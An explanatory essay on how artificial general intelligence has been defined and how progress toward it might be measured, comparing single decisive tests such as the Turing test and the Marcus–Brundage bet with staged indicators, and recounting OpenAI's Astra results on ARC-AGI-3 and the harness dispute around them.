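# Single tests or staged indicators for measuring progress toward AGI

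## What AGI means and how progress toward it can be measured

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, artificial intelligence that matches people across a wide range of cognitive rather than physical tasks. The usual contrast is with narrow AI, such as Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997 but could only play chess. Researchers disagree about which tasks belong in the range, how well a system must perform them and which people it must match, and there is no accepted test for when a system has become an AGI.

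AI companies put AGI in their mission statements, forecasters predict when it will arrive, and some researchers use it to mark the point where AI's risks become extreme. In September 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, said that AGI might have arrived or be imminent with its new model Astra. That month, Musser observed in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that AI had met some older definitions of AGI years earlier but still lacked faculties that other definitions require. Anyone who wants to measure progress toward AGI therefore has to specify whose definition they are using, and then choose a way to measure it.

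### Where the term came from

The first known use of the term AGI is in a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland. *Nanotechnology and International Security* warned that self-replicating factories and automated armies could make a standoff between equal powers unstable. By AGI, Gubrud meant systems at least as complex and as fast as the human brain, able to gather general knowledge and reason from it, and fit for almost any job in industry or war that would otherwise need a human mind. This definition was largely about whether systems could replace people in work such as running a mine, flying an aeroplane or planning a battle, and it did not require them to copy the brain or be conscious.

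The term came into wider use from a separate source. Around 2002 the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on attempts to build AI with broad, human-level abilities, under the working title "Real AI". In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls emailing friends to ask for a less controversial title. Shane Legg, a former employee of Goertzel's who later co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel explained in MIRI's *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013) that "Real AI" was a problem because narrow AI is real AI too. "Strong AI" was also in use, but its opposite, "weak AI", seemed insulting to the people who built existing systems, and the philosopher John Searle had already given "strong AI" a different meaning, concerning whether a programmed computer has a mind. Goertzel heard of Gubrud's paper only some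 years later.

These accounts differ slightly on dates. Goertzel puts Legg's suggestion at about 2002 and the book at 2005, while *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote, gives 2001 and 2007. The change in meaning matters more than the dates. Gubrud had defined AGI by what it could replace. Goertzel and Pennachin's book added the ability to learn. Its definition, as Burnell and colleagues quote it, covers systems with some self-understanding and self-control that can solve varied problems and learn to solve new ones unknown to them at their creation. Current definitions still differ in whether they emphasize what AGI can replace or what it can learn.

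### Four working definitions

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is attractive because the economy provides a measure of progress. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) grant this in *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* but raise two problems. Some abilities that people associate with intelligence, such as emotional understanding, have no clear price. And a system may be capable of a job that law or custom keeps it from doing, so the economic value it produces would understate its ability. The principles that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published in 2026 give AGI less prominence than the charter did, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

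Legg's own definition has no economic criterion. In a 2023 podcast interview, Patel's *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, Legg described AGI as a machine able to do "the sorts of cognitive things that people can typically do", possibly more. The word "typically" excludes feats that only a few people manage. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* describes Legg's later scale, on which "minimal AGI" handles the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, while "full AGI" also covers exceptional achievements such as devising a new scientific theory. The basic wording has also changed. Marcus, in *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, quotes a version in which AGI must beat typical human performance on virtually all such tasks, and objects that this changes the standard he and Legg had used when discussing the term a year before.

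*ARC-AGI Series*, a paper from the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI tests, ARC Prize, defines AGI as a system that learns as efficiently as a human across tasks that neither it nor its developers had anticipated. This draws on the work of the AI researcher François Chollet, who in 2019 defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, given what it already knew (its priors), how much relevant information it had encountered (its experience) and how much the new tasks differed from the old. If two players start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at an unfamiliar game, one after ten rounds and the other after ten million, they are equally skilled, but the first is far more intelligent by Chollet's definition. The foundation rejects the economic definition of AGI because, with enough training data, developers can make a system skilled at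 almost any known task, and that skill reveals little about how the system would cope with an unknown one.

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) stay closer to Legg but use a more specific human benchmark, defining AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They divide this into ten abilities drawn from a standard psychological theory of human intelligence, weight them equally, and treat a score of 100% as AGI. They state that this is "human-level AI, not economy-level AI", and that the score does not directly predict how much work machines will take over.

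The table sets each definition beside an invented system that would fall short of it.

| Definition | What a system must match | An invented system that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | More than human performance at most economically valuable work, with high autonomy | An expert adviser that needs a person to direct every step |
| Legg, in the interview with Patel | The cognitive things people can typically do | A skilled analyst that cannot follow live video |
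| ARC Prize | Human efficiency at learning new skills | A champion at every known game that needs millions of rounds to learn another |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | The versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult | A fine scholar that stores no new memories |

The systems in the last column are not interchangeable. The games champion might well earn enough to cover its costs, and a system that learned quickly but knew almost nothing could do well by the ARC Prize's standard and badly by that of Hendrycks and colleagues. The definitions also differ in how much they demand. OpenAI's threshold is two levels above Legg's on the scale that Morris and colleagues propose. Two people could therefore agree on all the facts about a system and still disagree about whether it is an AGI.

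### Three forms of measurement

Settling on a definition does not settle how to measure against it. The simplest form is pass or fail: a single task, or a fixed set of tasks, with a threshold above which the system counts as an AGI. Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, in which a judge tries to tell a machine's typed conversation from a person's, is the best-known ancestor. A more recent proposal, from the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman, would give a system $100,000 and see whether it can turn the money into $1 million within several months. (Suleyman offered it as a test of "artificial capable intelligence", a neighbouring idea.)

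Evaluators can instead assign a system to one of several ordered levels, each with a stated condition for reaching it. This approach is modeled on the scale for self-driving cars, which runs from no automation to full automation and lets regulators discuss a partly automated car without arguing over whether it "really" drives itself.

Progress can also be measured without dividing it into levels. A cognitive profile is a set of separate scores, one for each ability. Burnell and colleagues propose ten abilities, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition, and would score each by the percentage of adults in a sample that the system outperforms. Other measures use a single continuous quantity, such as the share of a set of paid jobs that a system completes. Levels, profiles and continuous quantities are all staged indicators, because each can show partial progress rather than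 only "AGI" or "not AGI".

Anyone can turn a profile into a total, then turn the total into a verdict by setting a threshold. Hendrycks and colleagues do this when they equate 100% with AGI. However, a reader who has only the verdict cannot recover the profile.

### What failing and passing can establish

If every AGI, under some definition, could perform a certain task, then success at the task is a necessary condition for being an AGI, and a system that fails is not one. Passing would establish that a system is an AGI only if success were a sufficient condition, meaning that nothing short of an AGI could perform the task. That is a much stronger claim, and the history of AI gives reason to doubt it. Chess, for example, once seemed to require general intelligence, but programs without it came to play well.

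Morris and colleagues apply the distinction to five challenges from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, which include understanding a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen and writing a 10,000-line program without bugs. They write that failing some of these might show that a system is not an AGI, but that it is unclear whether passing all of them would show that it is. However, a system with no robot body would fail the kitchen test, and under Legg's definition, which concerns only cognitive tasks, that failure would not be evidence that the system isn't an AGI.

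Testing a system on more tasks helps, but it does not settle whether the system is general. Burnell and colleagues argue that a system that lags behind people in any one of the ten abilities they list clearly lacks the generality of human intelligence. Yet they would want further scrutiny even of a system at the 99th percentile in all ten, since no sample of people captures the full range of what humans can do. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a study of how to judge claims about AGI, adds that success on a set of tasks is only as general as the set, and that the party making the claim often chose it. The same study also gives the best counterargument, which is that if a system produces expert work across a wide range of paid mental labour, demanding further evidence of generality can seem more metaphysical than practical.

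Legg gets around the problem by treating a failed search as sufficient. The system first passes a broad suite of tests. People then deliberately look for a cognitive task that humans can typically do and the machine cannot. If they find none, Legg told Patel, "for all practical purposes, you have an AGI". In the later version that The Decoder describes, the search lasts months and the searchers have full access to the system. ARC Prize (2025) uses a similar criterion, under which AGI will have arrived when no tasks remain that are easy for humans and hard for AI. This seems the most defensible way to get from passing tests to a positive verdict, but the verdict's reliability depends on who searches, for how long, and whether they wanted to find a gap.

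### One uneven system, measured three ways

A system might outperform 99% of adults at mathematics, 50% at writing and only 1% at remembering things from one day to the next.

A pass-or-fail test gives a single result that depends on the task. The same system can pass a mathematics examination but fail a week-long project in which each day's work builds on earlier decisions, and neither result could be inferred from the other.

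The level a system reaches can depend on whether the rule requires it to perform well on most tasks or on all of them. Morris and colleagues define their levels by performance on most tasks, and one of their middle levels starts at the 50th percentile. If the three abilities represent the whole range of tasks, the system reaches that level because it meets the threshold on two of them. If the rule required all tasks, the system's weak memory would keep it at the lowest level.

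The profile is 99, 50 and 1. It shows that the system is very weak in one area, but it doesn't settle whether the system is AGI. Averaging the scores gives 50, the same as for a system that scores 50 in every area, even though the two would be very different to work with.

The system is not an AGI by Legg's definition, because people typically remember what happened yesterday. Real systems have had somewhat similar gaps. In 2023 Legg told Patel that language models had something like working memory, in the text they were processing, and something like slowly acquired knowledge, from training, but nothing in between that would let them hear a name and recall it the next day. Two years later Hendrycks and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5 full marks for mathematics, zero for storing long-term memories and 57% overall.

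This unevenness is called jaggedness. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes models that reach expert level on many hard tasks but fail at others that most people find simple. The image goes back to a 2023 field experiment with management consultants, recounted in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026). AI substantially improved the consultants' performance on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that looked very similar. The gaps are therefore hard to predict, and general progress does not close them by itself. Toner observes in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* that AI models keep getting better but also keep being bad at things, in ways that are "kind of confusing".

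Measuring AGI is harder than examining people because AI systems have jagged abilities, meaning they can be strong at some tasks and weak at others. Human abilities tend to rise and fall together, so examiners can infer a fair amount about a person's other abilities from a modest sample of tasks. An employer can assume that a brilliant mathematician will remember the job interview, but evaluators have to test an AI system's memory separately, even if it excels at mathematics.

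People who accept all this still draw different conclusions. Some want one decisive test, while others prefer levels, a profile of abilities, or measures of the real work AI can do. A few would stop asking whether AGI has arrived. They disagree about how to combine separate scores into a verdict, which humans a system has to match, and who may declare that it has reached AGI.

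## The case for one decisive test

Early in September 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*. He was referring to OpenAI's Astra, whose release OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had already called the beginning of "the AGI era". The AGI Society examined both statements in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) and found that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a threshold, so there was nothing to check. If both had committed years earlier to one task, the argument in September would have been about whether Astra could do it, and a test could have settled that in an afternoon, or in a year for some of the tasks below.

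The main attraction of a single test is that people who name the task publicly in advance can't easily change it once the result is in, and this binds sceptics as much as enthusiasts. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, describe a Turing test that they ran in Finnish and expected the AI model to fail. They had registered both their prediction and their criterion for a pass beforehand, so when the model passed, they had to report it.

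People can also bet on a yes-or-no outcome. In 2022 Gary Marcus offered Elon Musk a bet on AGI, to be decided by the five challenges that Morris and colleagues later discussed. Vivek Wadhwa matched the stake and other experts raised the pool to $500,000 (Marcus and Wadhwa, 2022), but Musk did not respond. A contract that depends on AGI, as OpenAI's with Microsoft did, also needs a clear answer, because the parties must know whether a payment is due.

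Another, less obvious argument is that a real task makes a system use its abilities together. Someone making coffee in a strange kitchen has to recognise a filter, guess which cupboard holds the cups and notice that the water tank is empty. A system could do well on separate tests of vision, planning and reasoning and still fail at this task. Šprogar (2025), in *Foundational Requirements for Artificial General Intelligence*, similarly argues that specialised systems can meet any one requirement for intelligence, and that the difficulty is meeting all of them at once.

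### Five proposed tasks

In Turing's imitation game, a person and a machine each try to convince a judge that they are the human. The judge may ask about any subject, so Turing thought a machine would have to imitate people in almost any field of human activity to succeed.

The AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed an employment test in 2005. It measures the percentage of all human jobs that machines can perform successfully, as McPherson (2021) explains in *The case for psychometric artificial general intelligence*. Nilsson was interested in human-level machine intelligence and could leave aside the question of what general intelligence is. Until someone sets a passing threshold, however, his measure is a staged indicator rather than a single test.

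Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested testing whether a machine could enter an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. The machine would have to find the coffee maker, coffee, water and a mug, and work out which buttons to press. Most adults could do this without thinking of it as an intellectual achievement, but it requires common sense that written examinations tend to miss.

Suleyman's test requires a system to turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months, which takes commercial judgment. He imagined the system researching a product, finding a manufacturer and running the sales with little human help. But a system that staked everything on a fair gamble paying ten times the stake would reach $1 million one time in ten, so a developer who ran ten copies could expect one to pass by luck. Evaluators would therefore have to look beyond the final balance to how the system made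 the money, or make it repeat the feat.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made the newest of the five proposals in February 2026. He suggested training a system on knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. (The News International's *New AGI benchmark* misprints 1915 as 1950.) The test fits Hassabis's own definition of AGI, a system with all the cognitive abilities that humans can have, since Einstein was able to make this discovery. It fits Legg's definition poorly, because that definition concerns what people can typically do, and most people could not discover general relativity.

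The test would also be awkward to run, and nobody appears to have tried. Far less text survives from before 1911 than developers use to train current models, so a system might fail because it had too little training data. Even a few pages of later physics in that data would invalidate a pass. The people supervising the test would know the answer and would have to avoid steering the system toward it.

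There was little evidence from such tests about Astra, the model that started the argument in September. For the imitation game, the AGI Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models, and it noted that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on several other dimensions that researchers have proposed.

### The imitation game with real judges

Turing's game has by far the best experimental record of the five tests. In March 2025, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reported the first pass of a standard three-party version. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) adds a longer version of the experiment.

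Each judge saw a split screen with two conversations, one with a person and one with a machine, and after five minutes had to pick the human. The participants were 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people recruited online, and the analysis covered 1,023 games. Judges who can't tell the difference should pick the machine half the time. The three-party format is harder for the machine than a two-party version, in which the judge talks to one partner and has no person to compare it with. In earlier three-party experiments, judges correctly identified older language models more than 90% of the time.

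Jones and Bergen gave some models only a minimal instruction to convince the judge that they were human, along with background on the game and recent news. They also gave others the persona of a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real human in 73% of games with the persona and 36% without it. The persona raised the rate for Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B from 38% to 56%.

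Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 205 new participants and a required length of fifteen minutes. They replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn by then, with GPT-5. Both GPT-5 and LLaMa passed.

Segersven and Henttonen changed the language and culture to Finnish. They had good reasons to expect the AI to fail, since there is less Finnish than English in training data, everyday Finnish differs greatly from written Finnish, and many Finns already use AI. To keep the researcher's skill at writing personas from affecting the result, they gave ChatGPT 5.2 a description of the game and had it write its own role prompt. The 36 judges asked whatever they liked for 30 to 100 minutes. Seventeen identified the human correctly, sixteen got it wrong and three were undecided.

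| Machine and instructions | Length of game | Verdicts that named the machine as the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 5 minutes | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 5 minutes | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, minimal instruction | 5 minutes | 36% |
| GPT-4o, minimal instruction | 5 minutes | 21% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | 5 minutes | 23% |
| GPT-5 with persona | 15 minutes | 59% |
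| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 15 minutes | 56% |
| ELIZA | 15 minutes | 17% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 with its own prompt, in Finnish | 30 to 100 minutes | 44%, with 8% undecided |

The Finnish result is weaker than it looks because a machine passed if the judges' accuracy did not differ significantly from chance, and a small experiment can easily miss a real difference. With 36 verdicts, the data are compatible with judges being right nearly two-thirds of the time. Jones and Bergen dealt with this problem by including ELIZA, which their judges reliably caught, and by showing that judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human significantly more often than the actual person, so their main result doesn't depend on failing to find a difference.

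Language models do pass the Turing test, but it is less clear what passing shows. Only 12% of the five-minute games involved questions about knowledge and reasoning, whereas 61% involved small talk. Not knowing something was one of the most reliable signs that a partner was human. A machine therefore has to withhold much of its knowledge to pass, because answering every question well would reveal that it is a machine. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen concludes that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness".

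Jones and Bergen argue that the models needed more than superficial tricks to pass. To reach 50%, a machine has to seem more human than half of the people it is compared with, and slang and typing errors would hardly be enough for that. Segersven and Henttonen likewise think that critics underrate how much unspoken knowledge a fluent conversation takes. In an earlier game among rock climbers, a model got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear. These are fair points, but they show only that passing takes real ability, not that the ability is general.

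Researchers have since extended the imitation game beyond conversation. Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026), in *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, ran 72,191 tests of 37 AI systems on six tasks, including captioning images, associating words and estimating colours. A test this broad is a set of separate comparisons, close to a profile of abilities.

### Tests that bundle several conditions

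An obvious remedy for the narrowness of one task is to require several. At the end of 2024 Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI, agreed on a list of ten. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, set these tasks:

- follow a new film, and answer questions about its plot and characters
- do the same for new novels, beyond the literal text
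- write engaging biographies and obituaries without invented facts
- learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description
- write Pulitzer-calibre books
- write Oscar-calibre screenplays
- make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries
- convert proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check

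Marcus gives $2,000 to charity if AI can do eight of these by the end of 2027, and Brundage gives $20,000 if it can't. A panel of judges acceptable to both will decide, which may take months. Ten unconnected systems would not count, but developers may use modest resources to tailor a system to a task. The two men suggest about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. They left out physical tasks such as cooking because they did not want the bet to depend on advances in robot hardware.

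The threshold is more demanding than it seems. Marcus and Brundage count four of the tasks as within reach of ordinary adults, two as needing an expert and four as at the limit of what the most proficient humans can do. A system that could do all of the first six would still need at least two of the last four to meet the threshold, and most people whose general intelligence is not in doubt will never manage any of those four.

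Forecasters distinguished between partial and full success. On Metaculus, a site that pools predictions, the 54 people who answered *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance. On a related question, forecasters gave AI a 96% chance of managing more than two of Marcus's proposed achievements before 2030. Under the terms of the bet, Brundage would lose whether a system managed seven tasks or none.

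Sources disagree about how many of the ten tasks AI had completed by late 2026. In a post quoted on the discussion thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, Marcus wrote that as far as he knew no AI had succeeded at any of them. According to an anonymous news summary, *Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived Following OpenAI's Astra Release*, he credited Astra with one or two. The quotation is better evidence of Marcus's view, but that view seems too strict. By OpenAI's account, Astra had just formalised and checked a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, which a more capable internal model had found. Astra had also used fewer moves than the median human on 96% of the levels in ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games. Neither result meets the terms of the bet. The proof-conversion task, for instance, now requires success on 20 papers out of 20. But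 it would be surprising if a serious attempt at the two corresponding tasks failed. The panel has not ruled, and the bet has a year to run.

Metaculus's long-running questions about when general AI will arrive also combine several conditions. The easier question requires a single system to pass a Turing test, use common sense to resolve ambiguous pronouns, do well on the mathematics section of the SAT (an American university entrance test) and explore the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The harder one requires a system to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, assemble a model car from instructions, and score highly on academic questions and programming problems. The system must also be unified, so four specialist systems joined together would not qualify.

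Fixed conditions can become outdated, however. The easier question allows fewer than ten SAT papers in the system's training data. That limit made sense when researchers trained a model for each task, but it is close to meaningless for a model trained on much of the internet. The question also ties its Turing test to the Loebner Prize, a contest that has since ended. Someone then has to decide what these conditions were meant to require, which partly removes the advantage of a test that nobody can reinterpret.

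Šprogar sets the strictest standard, under which failing any one of twelve requirements rules a system out as an AGI. The tests involve no language or human knowledge. At each step the system receives ten binary signals whose meaning it does not know, and it has to predict the next ten. It counts as having learned a sequence once it can reproduce all of it unaided. Two of the requirements are that every copy of a system starts from the same uninformed state and that the same inputs always leave it in the same condition. Because the tests are public, Šprogar concedes that a developer could engineer a system to pass them. A pass is meaningful only if the developers did not know the tests, and Šprogar knows of no such pass.

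### Is a test that proves little still worth having?

McPherson has other objections to these tests besides their narrowness. General intelligence includes adapting to the unforeseen, and a task that everyone knows in advance cannot test that. The result is only pass or fail, so two systems that both fail look the same even if one came close, and a developer who learns only that the system failed doesn't know what to fix. Most of these tests rely on human judges, who are expensive and may disagree. Judges can also be fooled. In the five-minute games, they picked ELIZA over a real person 23% of the time, about as often as they picked GPT-4o, and some explained that it was too rude or sarcastic to be an AI.

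Failing a hard test rules out AGI only if any AGI would have to pass it. The usual defense of hard tests, that failure is informative even if success proves little, therefore doesn't apply to discovering general relativity, which Legg's definition of AGI does not require. A better test is a task that almost anyone can do and machines cannot. By that standard, Wozniak's test of making coffee is far better than discovering general relativity, at least if the definition of AGI includes control of a body.

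The imitation game is poor even at ruling out general intelligence. As Jones and Bergen observe, a language model with no prompt would fail for trivial reasons, such as admitting that it is an AI. GPT-4.5 had the same knowledge when it was losing to the students as when it was beating them. Bergen concludes more narrowly that the models can appear human but are less good at working out for themselves how to do so. That may be a real gap, but it is hard to see why a general intelligence would have to be good at impersonation.

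Šprogar presents the tests only as a filter, so they are the clearest example of the reply. Their value depends on whether the twelve requirements are necessary, which Šprogar offers as a hypothesis. Šprogar writes that a demonstrably unintelligent system that met all twelve would refute it. This seems backwards, because such a system would show only that the requirements are not sufficient, which Šprogar already grants. Showing that a requirement is not necessary would take a generally intelligent system that lacked it. If a machine could do any intellectual job but did not always respond identically to the same history, most people would give up that requirement rather than deny that the machine was generally intelligent.

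### Moving the goalposts

AI enthusiasts have long complained that whenever a machine passes a test, sceptics decide that the test never mattered. This happened with chess and has largely happened with the Turing test. The issue has not arisen for the other four tasks because no machine has clearly passed them.

In the case of the Turing test, the charge mostly fails. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block had argued by 1981 that a machine could produce the right conversation without understanding, more than forty years before any machine passed. Running the test then gave new reasons for doubt that people could not have known beforehand. GPT-4o scored about the same as a chatbot from the 1960s, and another model's score rose from 36% to 73% when it was told to adopt a persona. A test that produces such results is not a good measure of intelligence.

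The complaint still has some merit. If the models had failed in 2025, some of the people who now call the test uninformative would surely have counted the failure against the models. Even Segersven and Henttonen, who were open about their expectations, used the same paper that reports the pass to recast the Turing test as a way to study whether AI can display membership of a social group. Two decades of earlier sociological work gave them grounds to do so, but their recasting shows that registering a criterion settles only whether a model passes, and people can still argue about what the result means unless someone has also written that down in advance.

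In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, a September 2026 post, the consultancy Forrester criticizes Marcus for answering Huang with the ten tasks instead of the definition he had helped to develop, which Hendrycks and colleagues published. Forrester also objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. A reader had made much the same point in a comment on the original bet, adding that Marcus had probably got a good deal.

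Forrester is right about the difficulty of the tasks, but the dates contradict its claim that Marcus changed his standard. Marcus and Brundage signed their list on 30 December 2024, well before the definition appeared and more than twenty months before Huang's post, and they drew it from essays Marcus had written in 2023 and 2024. They also stated at the time that success on eight of the ten tasks would be strong evidence for the "general" in artificial general intelligence. Marcus therefore already had two standards before Astra's result, and in September he cited the harder one.

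## What happened when a model passed ARC-AGI-3

Most proposed tests of AGI have never had a serious candidate, but ARC-AGI-3 had one within six months. ARC Prize released the test in March 2026 with a hidden set of tasks, a measured human baseline and a written condition for beating it. In September, OpenAI's Astra met that condition under one of two setups, but ARC Prize declined to call Astra an AGI. ARC Prize designed its test more carefully than most, so the episode is good evidence of how much passing a test can show about whether a system is an AGI.

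### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet's 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the basis for all the ARC tests, expresses efficient learning as a formula. For each task, the numerator is how far the task goes beyond what the system's training prepared it for, and the denominator is the sum of the system's built-in knowledge and its experience. The system's intelligence is roughly the average of this ratio over a range of tasks. More practice may make a system more skilled, but it also increases the denominator.

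No one can simply calculate the formula, because its quantities depend on the length of the shortest program that solves a task, and there is no general method for finding that length. The ARC tests are therefore designed to limit these quantities. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), the tasks assume only "core knowledge" that children typically have before the age of four, such as the idea that objects persist and can collide. Each task also follows its own logic, so practising on one should help little with another.

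### From coloured grids to games without rules

ARC-AGI-1 (2019) consists of puzzles on coloured grids. The player typically sees three examples of an input grid and its correct output, then has to work out the rule and apply it to a new input. In an invented example, the rule might be to recolour the largest shape. Chollet and colleagues report that two people who tried the private tasks scored 97% and 98%. ARC-AGI-2 (2025) kept the format but used rules with more steps. People need about 300 seconds for one of its tasks, compared with 30 for an ARC-AGI-1 task, according to the technical paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

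ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with 135 games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid, can press a few keys or click on a cell, and gets no instructions, not even about what counts as winning. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. Each game starts with an easy level, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* traces how two leading models handled the benchmark's games in May 2026. In one game, cd82, the screen shows a container, some paint and a target pattern in the top-left corner. One key rotates the container and another dips it in the paint. The player has to discover what both keys do, realise that the aim is to reproduce the target, and turn the container the right way before dipping it. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 identified the rotation key by its fourth move and the dipping key by its sixth, but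 never combined the two and scored 0%. GPT-5.5 mistook the game for one about sand. In another game, Opus 4.7 won the first level in 37 moves with a wrong theory of what clicking did, then kept to that theory and got stuck on the second.

A player's score depends on the number of actions it takes. For each level, the scorer divides the human baseline, roughly the median for people playing the game for the first time, by the number of actions the AI took, and squares the result:

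level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

If the baseline is 10 actions, an AI that takes 20 gets 25% for the level, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. The ratio is squared to penalise trying everything until something works. Only moves that affect the game count, so thinking doesn't lower the score. Later levels carry more weight, and an AI that beats the baseline gets a little extra credit, up to a cap. To beat the test, a system has to match human efficiency, on average, across private games it has never seen.

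Even these rules changed early on. At launch, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the baseline was the second-best of ten players and there was no extra credit. ARC Prize had relaxed both rules by 20 April, when no model had reached 1%, so the change probably wasn't meant to favour anyone.

### From under 1% to 99.9%

The table shows how quickly the scores rose. ARC Prize's standard harness, the software around a model during a test, is the same for every company's model. The last column gives scores with settings that the model's own provider designed. The table combines the launch figures with later ones from ARC Prize's *Results* and, for the autumn models under the standard harness, from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

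| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider's settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

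The choice of harness even affects which model ranks higher. In November, OpenAI's model scored higher than Anthropic's with the providers' settings but eleven points lower without them.

Astra's efficiency surprised ARC Prize, which built the test. According to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation had expected action efficiency to keep separating humans from AI, because a model might solve a game but need far more exploration than a person. With OpenAI's settings and maximum reasoning, Astra took on average 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline. It kept terse notes in a kind of algebra, recording where objects were and the sequence of moves to make.

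### What OpenAI's harness kept

On each turn of a game, the model receives the current screen, reasons privately, and replies with an action. The two harnesses differ in what happens after the reply.

The standard harness carries the text of a model's reply into the next turn but not its private reasoning, so any reasoning it needs later has to be in its visible notes. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, about the earlier model Sol, reports that the harness also cut off the oldest part of the history as the game went on. A model could therefore lose both its reasons for an earlier move and the record of what the move did.

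ARC Prize calls the alternative the Provider Adapter. It differs in two ways:

1. The private reasoning stays in the conversation, so the model can build on its earlier thoughts.
2. When the conversation grows too long, the software replaces it with a summary and carries on, which OpenAI calls compaction.

Both settings are ordinary features of OpenAI's API, and OpenAI trains and deploys its models with them. Neither gives the model any information about the games.

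ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort with each harness (costs to the nearest $100):

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
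| extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

With the adapter, reasoning effort made little difference to Astra's score. Astra with the adapter and no reasoning effort scored 34 points higher than Astra at maximum effort without it. With no reasoning effort, there was presumably little private reasoning to preserve, so most of that gain probably came from the fuller history. More effort also tended to make a run cheaper, perhaps because a model that learns a game sooner needs fewer turns to finish it.

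The best run cost about $340 for each of the 55 games in the set. ARC Prize had paid its human players about $13 per game they attempted, before bonuses. The scoring rule does not count thinking, so this gap does not affect the 99.9% score.

OpenAI and ARC Prize had already argued about these settings in the summer. Sol had scored 7.8% on the official test, while OpenAI reported 38.3% with retained reasoning and compaction, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. (That is a nearly fivefold increase, but OpenAI's title refers to a tripling, so the two figures may come from different sets of games.) Chollet responded with a rule that testers could not use a harness built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but could use general settings available to every customer if they reported the settings and the cost.

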